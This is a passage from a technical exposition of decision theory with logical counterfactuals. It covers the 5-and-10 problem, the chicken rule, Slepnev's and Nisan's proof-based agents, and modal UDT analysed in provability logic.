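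Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample all the same, which he presents in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
def A():
    if PA_proves("A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 10"):
        return 1
    return 2

def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    return 0 if PA_proves("0 = 1") else 10
```

PA proves that action 1 would yield 0, although we would expect it to yield 10 because PA is consistent. The argument inside PA starts from the assumption that A() = 1 and U() is not 0.

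1. By the code of U, PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it is consistent.
2. By the code of A, PA proves "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 10", since otherwise A would have returned 2.
3. PA can check that proof and see that A's test succeeds, so PA also proves A() = 1.
4. From lines 2 and 3, PA proves U() = 10. By the code of U, it then proves that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

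So PA proves "A() = 1 ⇒ U() = 0". It doesn't prove the opposite implication, "A() = 1 ⇒ U() ≠ 0", because PA can't prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, A's test would succeed trivially and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. One implication has a proof and the other has none, so the difference in proof length is as large as possible. According to the conjecture, if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. In fact the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

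Eisenstat allows that we might be unsure what to expect in a world where the agent does something it provably doesn't do, and might give some probability to both 10 and 0. It would still be strange to be certain of 0. He traces the mistake to line 2, an inference from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't how we work out what an action would bring about. Surgery on a causal graph blocks this kind of inference, but Eisenstat notes that logic doesn't yet have a good counterpart to such surgery.

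The counterexample holds even when both proofs exist. Suppose A searches only proofs up to length n. The proof that action 1 leads to 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. PA can now also prove that action 1 leads to 10, because a step-by-step computation of A shows that it returns 2, which makes the implication vacuously true. But this proof must be longer than n, because if A had found it, A would have taken action 1.

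*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding the facts we care about as axioms. In Eisenstat's example, these are "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". Together with PA they are contradictory, so they imply both outcomes, but U() = 10 follows directly from the code, while U() = 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. The post gives a statement a score close to 1 when its proof is much shorter than that of its negation, so the score correctly favours 10. According to a note now at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

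*Counterfactual Induction* builds the same idea into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving or refuting them. The variant gives definite answers about impossible worlds but requires a more general notion of probability. Acting on a definite answer can still be a mistake, as PA's proof that action 1 yields 0 shows.

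## Making one's own action unprovable

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes the $5 because S can prove that it won't take the $10. Nesov's remedy was to build the agent so that no sound S can prove such a thing. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether S proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. This is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe", after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

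In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov says he first stated the rule explicitly that April, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule led to a clean theorem once Slepnev gave the agent an oracle.

### The three steps

The agent has the source code of U and of itself, a finite list of actions, and a provability oracle for S. It works as follows:

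1. For each action a in turn, ask whether S proves A() ≠ a. If it does, return a and stop.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves A() = a ⇒ U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

In step 2, the agent can first ask a halting oracle whether S proves such an implication for some u. If so, the agent searches the proofs until it finds one.

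One reader objected that a halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, whereas A and U call the oracle themselves. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only whether a search through the proofs of S halts, and that this search is an ordinary program even though the sentences it looks for mention A and U. S needs some axioms about the oracle, but for Newcomb's problem it seems enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

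### The optimality theorem

Suppose that S is sound and that for every action a it proves an implication A() = a ⇒ U() = u(a). Then the chicken rule never fires, S proves exactly one utility for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest u(a) and receives that utility. The proof is short:

1. If the rule fired for an action a, S would have proved A() ≠ a and the agent would have returned a. A sound S proves nothing false, so the rule doesn't fire, and S doesn't prove A() ≠ a for any action.
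2. Suppose S proved both "A() = a ⇒ U() = u" and "A() = a ⇒ U() = v" for different numbers u and v. U returns only one number, so S would also prove A() ≠ a, which line 1 excludes.
3. The agent therefore finds u(a) for each action, whatever order it searches in, and returns the action with the highest one. The implication for that action is true because S is sound, so U returns this utility.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the code of U that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and action 2 yields 1,000, so the agent returns 1. The implication "A() = 2 ⇒ U() = 1,000,000,000" is still vacuously true, but S can no longer prove it. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent takes the $10. The Löbian derivation of taking the $5 needed the step "if S proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5". That step now fails, because a proof of A() = 5 would give a proof of A() ≠ 10, and an agent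 that checks the $10 first would respond by taking the $10.

Someone asked what the agent adds, since a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev answered that the same agent A works for many different world programs. The proof uses only the provable implications about U.

"Best" in this theorem means best according to what S proves. In a fair problem with payoff function f, the agent makes the truly best choice if u(a) = f(a) for every action a. The theorem doesn't assume this equality, which fails in a case we discuss later.

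### Why S cannot prove the theorem

If S proved that the agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, it would also prove A() ≠ 2. The rule would then make the agent return 2, and S would have proved a falsehood. S also can't prove line 1 of the argument, "S does not prove A() ≠ a". That line implies that S is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent S can't prove its own consistency.

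A sound system S can't prove A() ≠ 2 if it is the system the agent consults, but this restriction doesn't apply to other systems. A reader thought Slepnev's argument was flawed because it shows that A() = 1, so the system we carry it out in also proves A() ≠ 2. That system doesn't have to be S. If S is PA, we can carry out the argument in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. An agent that consults ZFC would work too, but our argument would then have to assume that ZFC is sound.

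We can show that the rule never fires using assumptions weaker than soundness. Suppose the agent has two actions, a and b, and checks a first. The code makes A() = a if S proves A() ≠ a. If S did prove A() ≠ a, it would also prove that this proof exists, and hence that A() = a, so S would be inconsistent. The consistency of S is therefore enough for a. For b, we need S to remain consistent when we add the axiom "S is consistent". The enlarged system proves that the rule has not fired for a, so if S proved A() ≠ b, the enlarged system would prove both A() ≠ b and A() = b. Both arguments come from the discussion under Slepnev's post.

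### Actions without a provable outcome

Slepnev's agent gives up if S proves no utility for some action. A reader suggested counting such an action as worth 0 and choosing among the rest as before. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but he was reluctant to call the agent optimal in such worlds, which often arise in games where the players' positions aren't symmetric. The value 0 is also arbitrary, because an action whose payoff S can't prove might pay a million or destroy everything the agent has.

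### Agents written as formulas

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, worked out the proofs in detail for an agent that is a formula of PA instead of a program with an oracle. The world is a function that returns a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players. The agent's formula takes as inputs the code number of this function and an index for the player it represents. The diagonal lemma allows the formula to refer to itself. The agent follows the first of these clauses that applies:

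1. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, it defects.
2. If PA proves that the agent defects, it cooperates.
3. If there are numbers a > b such that PA proves that cooperating pays a and defecting pays b, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise it defects.

Clauses 1 and 2 are the chicken rule. Nisan's results assume that PA stays consistent when we add the axiom "PA is consistent", which is the weaker condition from the discussion of Slepnev's agent. In a problem where each action has a fixed payoff, the agent cooperates if and only if cooperating has the higher payoff.

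The Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents takes more work. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player −1. The players use the same formula with different indices, so PA has to prove that they act alike. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that this was unnecessary, and Nisan later found a proof that goes through three cases:

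- PA is inconsistent. It then proves everything, including that each player cooperates, so both defect by clause 1.
- PA is consistent, but adding "PA is consistent" makes it inconsistent. PA then proves its own inconsistency and so, by the first case, that each player defects. Both cooperate by clause 2.
- Both systems are consistent, so the chicken clauses don't apply. If one player cooperates, PA must have proved some a > b for that player. Cooperating can pay only 1 or −1 and defecting only 2 or 0, and PA can't prove any other value without refuting an action. That leaves a = 1 and b = 0, which means PA has proved that the players act alike. It then proves the same payoffs for the other player, who also cooperates.

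The players act alike in all three cases, and this can be proved in PA without determining which case holds. PA therefore proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both players cooperate by clause 3.

The formula doesn't treat the two actions equally, since it defects whenever it finds no proof in favour of cooperating. Nisan therefore also considered the game with the labels exchanged, where both agents should choose the action called "defect". They do choose it, though this was only a conjecture at first. Exchanging the labels in the first proof isn't enough, because the new proof must also show that clause 3 doesn't apply.

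The commenter AlexMennen proposed a weaker test for clause 3. The agent would cooperate if, for some number a, PA proves that the payoff is at least a for cooperating and at most a for defecting. Such an agent could choose between actions even if PA can't prove their exact payoffs.

### Lower bounds instead of exact utilities

Exact payoffs cause a separate problem when utilities are real numbers. Two definitions may describe the same real number without any general method for finding this out, even with a halting oracle, so the agent may be unable to tell which utility is highest. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a LessWrong post from January 2012, avoids this by having the agent prove lower bounds. The agent lists proofs of statements

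A() = a ⇒ U() ≥ u,

where u is a rational number, for a fixed time t. It then returns the action with the highest u it has found. It needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule.

This works for the same reason as Slepnev's 2010 algorithm. The highest bound on the list is about the action the agent takes, so a sound S can't have proved it vacuously. It also works when payoffs are irrational. If the best action yields π and the next best yields 3, a proof that the best action yields at least 3.1 is enough.

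Nesov suggested replacing the time limit with upper and lower bounds for each action, so that the agent acts once the intervals no longer overlap. In reply, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* gave a case where this fails. Suppose S quickly proves A() ≠ 1. It then proves that both bounds are 0 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so the agent takes both boxes, even though everything S proved is true. A low estimate for an action the agent doesn't take can mislead an agent that stops as soon as the intervals separate, but not one that waits for high lower bounds. Nesov pointed out that adding the chicken rule would make the interval method work.

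We also can't remove the time limit from the lower-bound agent. Suppose the agent used a more powerful oracle to survey every provable bound, and returned an error if there was no highest one. Let X be the statement that the agent returns an error. If S proved X, it would also prove that the agent takes none of its actions. Every bound for every action would then be provable, so there would be no highest one and the agent would return an error. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and the agent does return an error.

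### Calculating what an agent without the rule will do

The agent that took the $5 in the previous section asked its oracle a fixed series of questions. An agent of this kind records the first utility that gets a "yes" for each action, then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If several actions tie, it takes the highest-numbered one. Benson-Tilsen shows how to calculate the choice of any such agent, assuming that PA is sound, the agent has finitely many actions, the problem is fair, and, for every action, PA proves the implication with the true payoff.

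For each action, the agent then records either the true payoff or the first utility it tests. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action, it also proves that taking the action implies any given utility, so the agent records the first one it tests. Otherwise PA proves only the implication with the true payoff, and the agent records that payoff.

Suppose the agent has two actions, a good one and a poor one. Let p be the true payoff of the poor action, p′ the first utility the agent tests for it, and g′ the first utility it tests for the good action. The agent takes the poor action exactly when p and p′ are each either greater than g′ or equal to it with the tie broken in favor of the poor action.

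To see why, suppose first that p and p′ both beat g′. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the good action, the agent would record g′ for the good action and either p or p′ for the poor one, so it wouldn't take the good action. PA proves this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the good action. Since PA is sound, the agent takes the poor action.

For the other direction, suppose the agent takes the poor action. Soundness implies that it recorded the true payoff p for that action. It must have recorded g′ for the good action, since the good action's true payoff would have won. So p beats g′. Now suppose p′ didn't beat g′. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the poor action, the agent would record p′ for the poor action, g′ would win, and the agent would not take the poor action. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove the false statement that the agent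 doesn't take the poor action. So p′ also beats g′.

The table applies this to payoffs of 5 and 10, with ties going to the 10.

| First utility tested for the 5 | First utility tested for the 10 | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The 5 |
| 0 | 0 | The 10 |
| 3 | 4 | The 10 |
| 7 | 4 | The 5 |
| Any | 5 or more | The 10 |

In the second row, the true payoff of 5 is higher than 0, but the first tests are equal and the code breaks that tie in favor of the 10. If it favored the 5 instead, the agent would take the 5, so an arbitrary detail of the code can halve the agent's payoff.

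With more than two actions, the same comparison between pairs produces a consistent ranking. We can find the agent's choice by going through the actions once and keeping the winner of each comparison.

### Is the chicken rule the only way?

Suppose a programmer must fix the order of the tests knowing the possible utilities, but not which action yields which utility. One safe choice is to start every list with ∞, a symbol that counts as higher than any number. No action's true utility exceeds ∞, so the condition for taking the poor action never holds.

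This is the chicken rule in a different form. U never returns ∞, so PA can prove "A() = a ⇒ U() = ∞" only by proving that the agent doesn't take action a. If PA did prove this, the agent would record ∞ for a and choose an action with ∞ recorded, which would contradict PA. If there is a highest possible utility, the agent can start with that instead of ∞.

Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other choice of first tests guarantees the best payoff. Suppose the lowest first test is g′, for some action i, and a possible utility y is higher than g′. Then there is a world where another action pays y and action i pays more than y. Both y and the first test for the other action beat g′, so the agent won't take action i. (If several actions share the lowest first test, let i be the one that loses ties to the others.)

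This argument works only if some possible utility is above y, and Benson-Tilsen states in the proof that the payoff of action i may be arbitrarily large. There are exceptions when only a few utilities are possible. Suppose each of two actions can yield only 0 or 10, ties go to action 2, and the agent tests 10 first for action 1 but 0 first for action 2.

- If only action 2 pays 10, the agent can't take action 1. It would have recorded 0 for action 1 and at least 0 for action 2, which wins ties.
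- If only action 1 pays 10, the agent can't take action 2. It would have recorded 0 for action 2, but it records 10 for action 1 in any case.

This agent always gets the best payoff, although it doesn't start with the highest utility for action 2.

The corollary also compares only agents that differ in the order of their questions, so it doesn't show that every proof-searching agent has to play chicken. The lower-bound agent succeeds without the rule by a different method, and a version of UDT in provability logic has no separate chicken step.

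### The order of the checks

Slepnev's description doesn't specify which action the agent checks first in step 1. The order can matter even though the rule never fires if S is sound. S can't prove that the rule never fires, so what the agent would do if it fired affects what S can prove. A 2013 LessWrong discussion showed that the order can stop two agents from cooperating.

Two agents of Slepnev's kind play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the first section (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect). They are identical except that the first agent checks "cooperate" first and the second checks "defect" first. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the rule would make the first agent cooperate and the second defect, with payoffs of 0 and 3 respectively.

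S can prove this conditional statement. If it also proved that cooperating gives the first agent 2, it could prove its own consistency, which no consistent S can do. It could therefore prove only a payoff of 0 for the first agent's cooperation, and defecting always gives more. For the same reason, it could prove only a payoff of 3, the highest in the game, for the second agent's defection. Neither agent can end up cooperating, whereas two agents that check the actions in the same order would both cooperate.

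One suggested repair has the agent go through the theorems of PA and take the first action it finds refuted. The same difficulty arises if the agents list the theorems in different orders, unless PA can prove that both would find the same action first.

The order can also matter to an agent on its own. In the world program from Eisenstat's counterexample, action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so any program that returns 1 gets 10. Slepnev's agent does well if it uses PA and checks action 2 first. If PA were inconsistent, the rule for action 2 would trigger, so PA can prove that if the agent takes action 1, PA is consistent and the payoff is 10.

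If the agent checks action 1 first, PA proves that action 1 pays 0. The argument inside PA supposes that the agent takes action 1 and considers the two ways this could happen:

- The rule fired for action 1. As we saw for the first action checked, PA is then inconsistent.
- Action 1 won the comparison in step 3. It then had a recorded utility of at least 5, which must be 10, since PA could prove any other such value only by refuting action 1. But if PA were inconsistent, the rule would fire for action 1 and the payoff would be 0. A proof that action 1 pays 10 therefore yields a proof that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem PA is inconsistent.

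PA is inconsistent in both cases, so the payoff is 0. The agent compares this 0 with the 5 for action 2, takes action 2, and gets 5. All the conditions of the optimality theorem hold, since PA is sound and proves exactly one utility for each action. However, PA proves that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is inconsistent, and the payoff it proves for action 1 comes from that impossible situation.

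### Self-knowledge, self-modification and the oracle

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. The rule limits only what the chosen system S can prove about the agent, so ZFC can still predict an agent that uses PA. Slepnev presents this limit as the purpose of the design. The agent is deterministic, but the oracle puts its determinism "just out of the formal system's reach", so S cannot rule out any action.

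A more serious problem is that a sound S can't contain good evidence about the agent's choice. In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem pictures a number only right before choosing it, so a brain scan can show that it will choose the 5. If we added this result to the agent's axioms, S would prove A() ≠ 10. The rule would then make the agent take the 10, so the axiom would be false. A person who learned the result of a reliable scan could accept it and still ask what taking the 10 would have brought.

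Nesov at first thought the rule offered a general way to construct counterfactual worlds, because it forces S to have a consistent theory of what follows from each action. He soon decided this was less interesting. One could get such theories by replacing A, wherever it occurs in the world, with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, but anyone who can find all those places has already solved the identification problem. Nesov thought the agent might still get the same result from the inside by making itself incomprehensible to S, without anyone having to find its copies.

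Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent would delete the rule from its code if it could, and leaves this open. An agent that assumed S to be sound might regard the rule as dead code, since it never fires. But deleting it would change what S can prove, and might therefore change the agent's choice. With the tests in the first row of the table, a successor without the rule would take the 5, and PA could prove this. However, PA can't prove outright that a successor with the rule would take the 10, because such a proof would trigger the rule. The agent's usual method of comparing provable outcomes therefore gives it no straightforward reason to keep the rule.

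An uncomputable oracle may be acceptable in a definition of the best choice, but nobody can build an agent that relies on one. *a model of udt without proof limits* describes an agent that solves Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma without a fixed limit on proof length. The agent fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. For agents that reason with probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares the chicken rule to occasionally taking each action at random, so that the agent gets some evidence about actions it would otherwise never take.

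## The best provable outcome in provability logic

Slepnev's 2011 agent finds one utility for each action and then compares them, so it needs the chicken rule to keep spurious proofs out of the comparison. Modal UDT can do without the rule because it starts with the outcomes. It first checks whether any action provably leads to the best outcome, then tries the second-best, and so on. This agent is simple enough to write in provability logic, where we can often work out by hand what it does.

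### The logic of the box

Provability logic is also called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas are built from variables p, q and so on, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □. Besides the ordinary laws of propositional logic, GL has two axioms:

- □(P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (□P ⇒ □Q)
- □(□P ⇒ P) ⇒ □P

It also has two rules: from P and P ⇒ Q infer Q, and from P infer □P. The first axiom is fact (b) from the proof of Löb's theorem, and the second is the version of Löb's theorem that PA proves about itself. Fact (c), □P ⇒ □□P, follows from these axioms.

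To turn a formula of GL into a sentence of arithmetic, we read □ as "PA proves" and replace the variables with arithmetical sentences. For example, □⊥ becomes "PA is inconsistent". If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence we can get from it this way. Solovay proved the converse, so GL proves every general principle about provability that PA can prove and this language can express. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, which means a program can determine whether GL proves any given formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the memory this needs grows only polynomially with the formula's length.

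### One solution for each equation

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed-point theorem in 1975. They showed that if every p in F(p) is in the scope of a □, then the equation p ⇔ F(p) has a solution, meaning a formula B that doesn't contain p and for which GL proves B ⇔ F(B). If C is another solution, GL proves B ⇔ C. Most proofs of the theorem include a method for computing B.

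| Equation | Solution |
|---|---|
| p ⇔ □p | ⊤ |
| p ⇔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ |
| p ⇔ □(p ⇒ q) | □q |

The second row shows that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. The condition on p is necessary, since every formula solves p ⇔ p and none solves p ⇔ ¬p.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) extends uniqueness to arithmetic. If PA proves that two arithmetical sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent, even if neither is a translation of a GL formula. An agent's behaviour therefore depends only on its equation, so two oracle programs written in different languages take the same action if PA proves the same equation for both.

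In the simplest case, from Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, an agent answers yes or no to an offer of chocolate. Let A mean that the agent says yes and U that it gets the chocolate. The agent says yes if and only if PA proves that saying yes brings chocolate, so A ⇔ □(A ⇒ U).

If U ⇔ A, the implication A ⇒ U is a tautology, so the agent says yes and gets the chocolate. Suppose instead that the offer rewards "no", so U ⇔ ¬A. Then A ⇒ U is equivalent to ¬A, and the equation becomes A ⇔ □¬A. Its solution is □⊥, because PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so A is false, and the agent says no and gets the chocolate.

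Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), also worked through these cases in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* and added one where U is false whatever the agent does. The agent fails to get the chocolate only in that case.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT extends this idea to any finite number of actions and outcomes. We write A = a for the sentence "the agent takes action a" and U = u for "outcome u occurs". As a program with a provability oracle, the agent looks like this:

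```
def A():
    for u in outcomes:        # from best to worst
        for a in actions:     # in a fixed order
            if PA_proves("A = a ⇒ U = u"):
                return a
    return default
```

The quoted sentence contains the current values of a and u.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn such a program into formulas. With two actions and three outcomes, for example, the agent can ask the oracle six questions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. We run the code for each set and note which action it returns. The formula for an action then lists the sets of answers that lead to it.

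For two actions and two outcomes the result is short. Let p mean that the agent takes action 1, so that ¬p means it takes action 2, and let q mean that the better outcome occurs. If action 2 is the default, modal UDT takes action 1 exactly if this formula holds:

□(p ⇒ q) ∨ (□(p ⇒ ¬q) ∧ ¬□(¬p ⇒ q)).

The first part covers the case where there is a proof that action 1 brings the better outcome. The second covers the case where there is a proof that action 1 brings the worse outcome and no proof that action 2 brings the better one.

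The world program may run the agent, so the formula for U can mention A outside a box. The agent can't run the world without starting an endless regress, so its formulas mention U only inside boxes. If we replace U in the agent's formulas with its definition in terms of A, every A is still inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then implies that the agent's action is well defined, and so is the outcome.

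### The guarantee

Suppose PA is sound and proves at least one implication of the form A = a ⇒ U = u. Let u\* be the best outcome that appears in any such provable implication. Then the agent receives u\*.

1. PA proves no implication with an outcome better than u\*, so the search passes over all of these outcomes.
2. When the search reaches u\*, it finds the first action a\* for which PA proves A = a\* ⇒ U = u\*. The agent takes a\*.
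3. The implication is true because PA is sound, and its first half is true because the agent took a\*. So U = u\*.

Slepnev's 2010 algorithm is safe for the same reason, though it considers only proofs up to a certain length. The argument needs no assumption about copies of the agent or how a predictor works, except that PA can prove a useful implication about them.

In a fair problem with payoff function f, this often makes the agent's choice truly optimal. If b is the best action and PA proves A = b ⇒ U = f(b), the agent receives an outcome at least as good as f(b), which is the best possible outcome in a fair problem. PA doesn't have to prove anything about the other actions, whereas Slepnev's 2011 agent gives up if even one action has no provable utility.

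An action can also be a whole plan, and an outcome can be a probability of success. Slepnev's slides illustrate this with the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The driver's route has two identical intersections. She gets home only if she continues at the first and exits at the second, but she can't remember whether she has already passed one. In Slepnev's version she sees a coin toss at each intersection, and her plan specifies what to do on heads and on tails.

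The four possible pairs of tosses are equally likely. If she does the same thing on heads and tails, she never gets home. If she continues on heads and exits on tails, she gets home only when the first toss is heads and the second is tails, which has a one in four chance. The reverse plan has the same chance of getting her home.

Modal UDT first looks for a plan that provably succeeds on all four pairs, then on exactly three, and so on. PA can prove that "continue on heads, exit on tails" succeeds on exactly one. The driver is therefore guaranteed at least a one in four chance of success, which is the highest possible.

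### Why it needs no chicken rule

A spurious proof can mislead an agent by giving a good action too low a value or a bad action too high a value. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent that took the $5 had accepted "taking the 10 yields 0". Modal UDT would check "taking the 10 yields 10" first, and since PA proves this from the code of the world, the search stops before reaching "taking the 10 yields 0". If PA proved too high a value for a bad action, the agent would take that action and PA would have proved a falsehood.

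We can see the second protection at work in Slepnev's treatment of Newcomb's problem. Let A mean that the agent takes only the opaque box. The best conceivable outcome is to get both the $1,000 and the $1,000,000. Neither choice brings it, but the agent checks it first:

1. Does PA prove that taking only the opaque box brings both sums? This amounts to asking whether PA proves ¬A. If it did, the agent would take only the opaque box, and A would be true.
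2. Does PA prove that taking both boxes brings both sums? This amounts to asking whether PA proves A. If it did, the agent would take both boxes, and A would be false.
3. Does PA prove that taking only the opaque box brings exactly the $1,000,000? It does, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

If PA is sound, the answer to the first two questions is no. These questions serve the same purpose as the chicken rule, because the agent would take any action that it could prove it won't take. This also happens whenever no action leads to the outcome at the top of the list.

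If some action does lead to the top outcome, PA may harmlessly prove that the agent doesn't take other actions. cousin_it originally claimed that the design makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein's correction, made in a comment, is that the agent either gets the best outcome on the list or finds no spurious implications. If PA proved A ≠ a for some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the top outcome. The search would then stop at that outcome, and by the guarantee the agent would receive it.

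### A chain of worlds

To find out what modal UDT does in a particular problem, we can evaluate its formulas one step at a time. Imagine worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinary connectives have their usual meaning within each world, and □ follows this rule:

□P is true at world n if P is true at every world below n.

There are no worlds below world 0, so every statement □P is true there, even □⊥. World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent.

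For formulas without variables, the chain answers two questions. PA proves such a formula exactly if it is true at every world. The formula is true in fact exactly if it is true at every world from some point on. The actual situation isn't any of the numbered worlds, because each one makes some statement in the series □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥, … true, and if PA is sound all of these are false. But the values always settle down. Once □P becomes false it stays false at all later worlds, and a formula contains only finitely many boxes. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the proof that they settle is in the work of the logician George Boolos. (Formulas with variables generally need branching trees of worlds instead of a chain.)

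Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction on the chain. Suppose □P ⇒ P is true at every world. At world 0, □P is true automatically, so P is true. Then □P is true at world 1, so P is true there too, and so on. The fixed-point theorem also becomes easy to understand. If every p in F(p) is inside a □, the value of F(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at lower worlds. The equation p ⇔ F(p) therefore determines a unique value of p at world 0, then at world 1, and so on.

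### The 5-and-10 problem on the chain

Let the outcomes be 10 and 5, and list the poor action first. The agent then goes through these implications in order:

1. A = 5 ⇒ U = 10
2. A = 10 ⇒ U = 10
3. A = 5 ⇒ U = 5
4. A = 10 ⇒ U = 5

At each world, it acts on the first implication that is true at all lower worlds.

- **World 0:** Every boxed statement is true, so the agent acts on implication 1. It takes the 5 and gets 5.
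- **World 1:** Implication 1 was false at world 0. Implication 2 was vacuously true there, so the agent takes the 10 and gets 10.
- **World 2:** Implication 2 was also true at world 1, this time because the agent took the 10 and got it. The agent takes the 10 again, and the same happens at every later world.

The agent therefore takes the 10, even though the list favours the 5. PA can't prove that the agent takes the 10, because the agent takes the 5 at world 0, but PA can prove that if PA is consistent, the agent takes the 10. PA doesn't refute either action, since the agent takes each at some world.

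If we list the 10 first, the agent takes it at world 0 and at every later world. PA then proves that the agent takes the 10 and does not take the 5. It also proves the spurious implication A = 5 ⇒ U = 10, which is harmless because the agent already has the best outcome. If PA is sound, it cannot prove which action an agent with the chicken rule takes.

We can stop the calculation early if the definition of U contains no boxes. Once a world has the same action and outcome as an earlier one, no further implication can fail, so every later world is the same.

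### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only outcomes that PA can prove, and the best available outcome may not be one of them. Suppose that action 1 brings a good outcome and action 2 a bad one if PA is consistent, and the reverse if PA is inconsistent. Since PA is in fact consistent, action 1 is the right choice. The table shows what modal UDT does at each world under each order of the two actions.

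| World | Action 1 listed first | Action 2 listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Action 1, bad | Action 2, good |
| 1 | Action 2, bad | Action 2, bad |
| 2 | Action 1, good | Action 1, good |
| 3 and later | Action 2, bad | Action 1, good |

The agent gets the good outcome only if the wrong action, action 2, comes first. If action 1 comes first, it turns out badly at world 0, so PA can't prove that action 1 brings the good outcome. If action 2 comes first, the agent doesn't try action 1 until world 2, where it turns out well, and PA proves that action 1 brings the good outcome.

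In one problem with three outcomes, the agent fails however the actions are ordered. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent does not take it, and to the best outcome otherwise.

Taking action 1 really would bring the best outcome. If PA is sound, it can't prove of any agent that takes action 1 that the agent doesn't take it. A program that always returns 1 therefore gets the best outcome. Modal UDT, with action 1 listed first, behaves as follows:

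- **World 0:** The agent acts on "action 1 brings the best outcome" and takes action 1. The statement □(A ≠ 1) is also true, like every boxed statement at this world, so the agent gets the worst outcome.
- **World 1:** That implication was false at world 0, but "action 2 brings the best outcome" was vacuously true there. The agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome.
- **World 2 and later:** Both implications with the best outcome have now failed, and "action 1 brings the middle outcome" failed at world 0. The first to pass is "action 2 brings the middle outcome", so the agent takes action 2 and gets that outcome.

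So the agent in fact takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. This agrees with the guarantee, because no action provably implies a better outcome. Listing action 2 first only means that the agent takes action 1 at world 1 instead of world 0. It still gets the worst outcome there, because it did not take action 1 at world 0.

PA proves that action 1 brings the worst outcome, and Löb's theorem shows why. Let X be the implication "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome". We reason inside PA:

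1. Suppose that X is provable and the agent takes action 1.
2. PA proves that action 2 brings the middle outcome, so the search never gets past that pair. With action 1 listed first, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 brings the best or the middle outcome.
3. Together with the proof of X, this gives two incompatible outcomes for action 1, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take it.
4. By the rules of the problem, action 1 then brings the worst outcome, so X is true.

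PA therefore proves □X ⇒ X, and by Löb's theorem it proves X. X is true, but only because the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent judges action 1 by a situation in which PA proves that the agent won't take it. The agent with the chicken rule did the same in Eisenstat's world when it checked action 1 first.

cousin_it suggested that the fair problems are those where every action provably leads to some outcome, and thought that modal UDT obviously gives the right answer in all of them. This problem meets that condition, since PA proves the worst outcome for action 1 and the middle one for action 2. It is also fair in the sense used here, because every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome and every agent that takes action 2 gets the middle one.

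However, PA can't prove that the problem is fair. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both take action 1 at world 1, but the first gets the best outcome there and the second gets the worst. This is because the second agent takes action 2 at world 0, which makes □(A ≠ 1) true at world 1.

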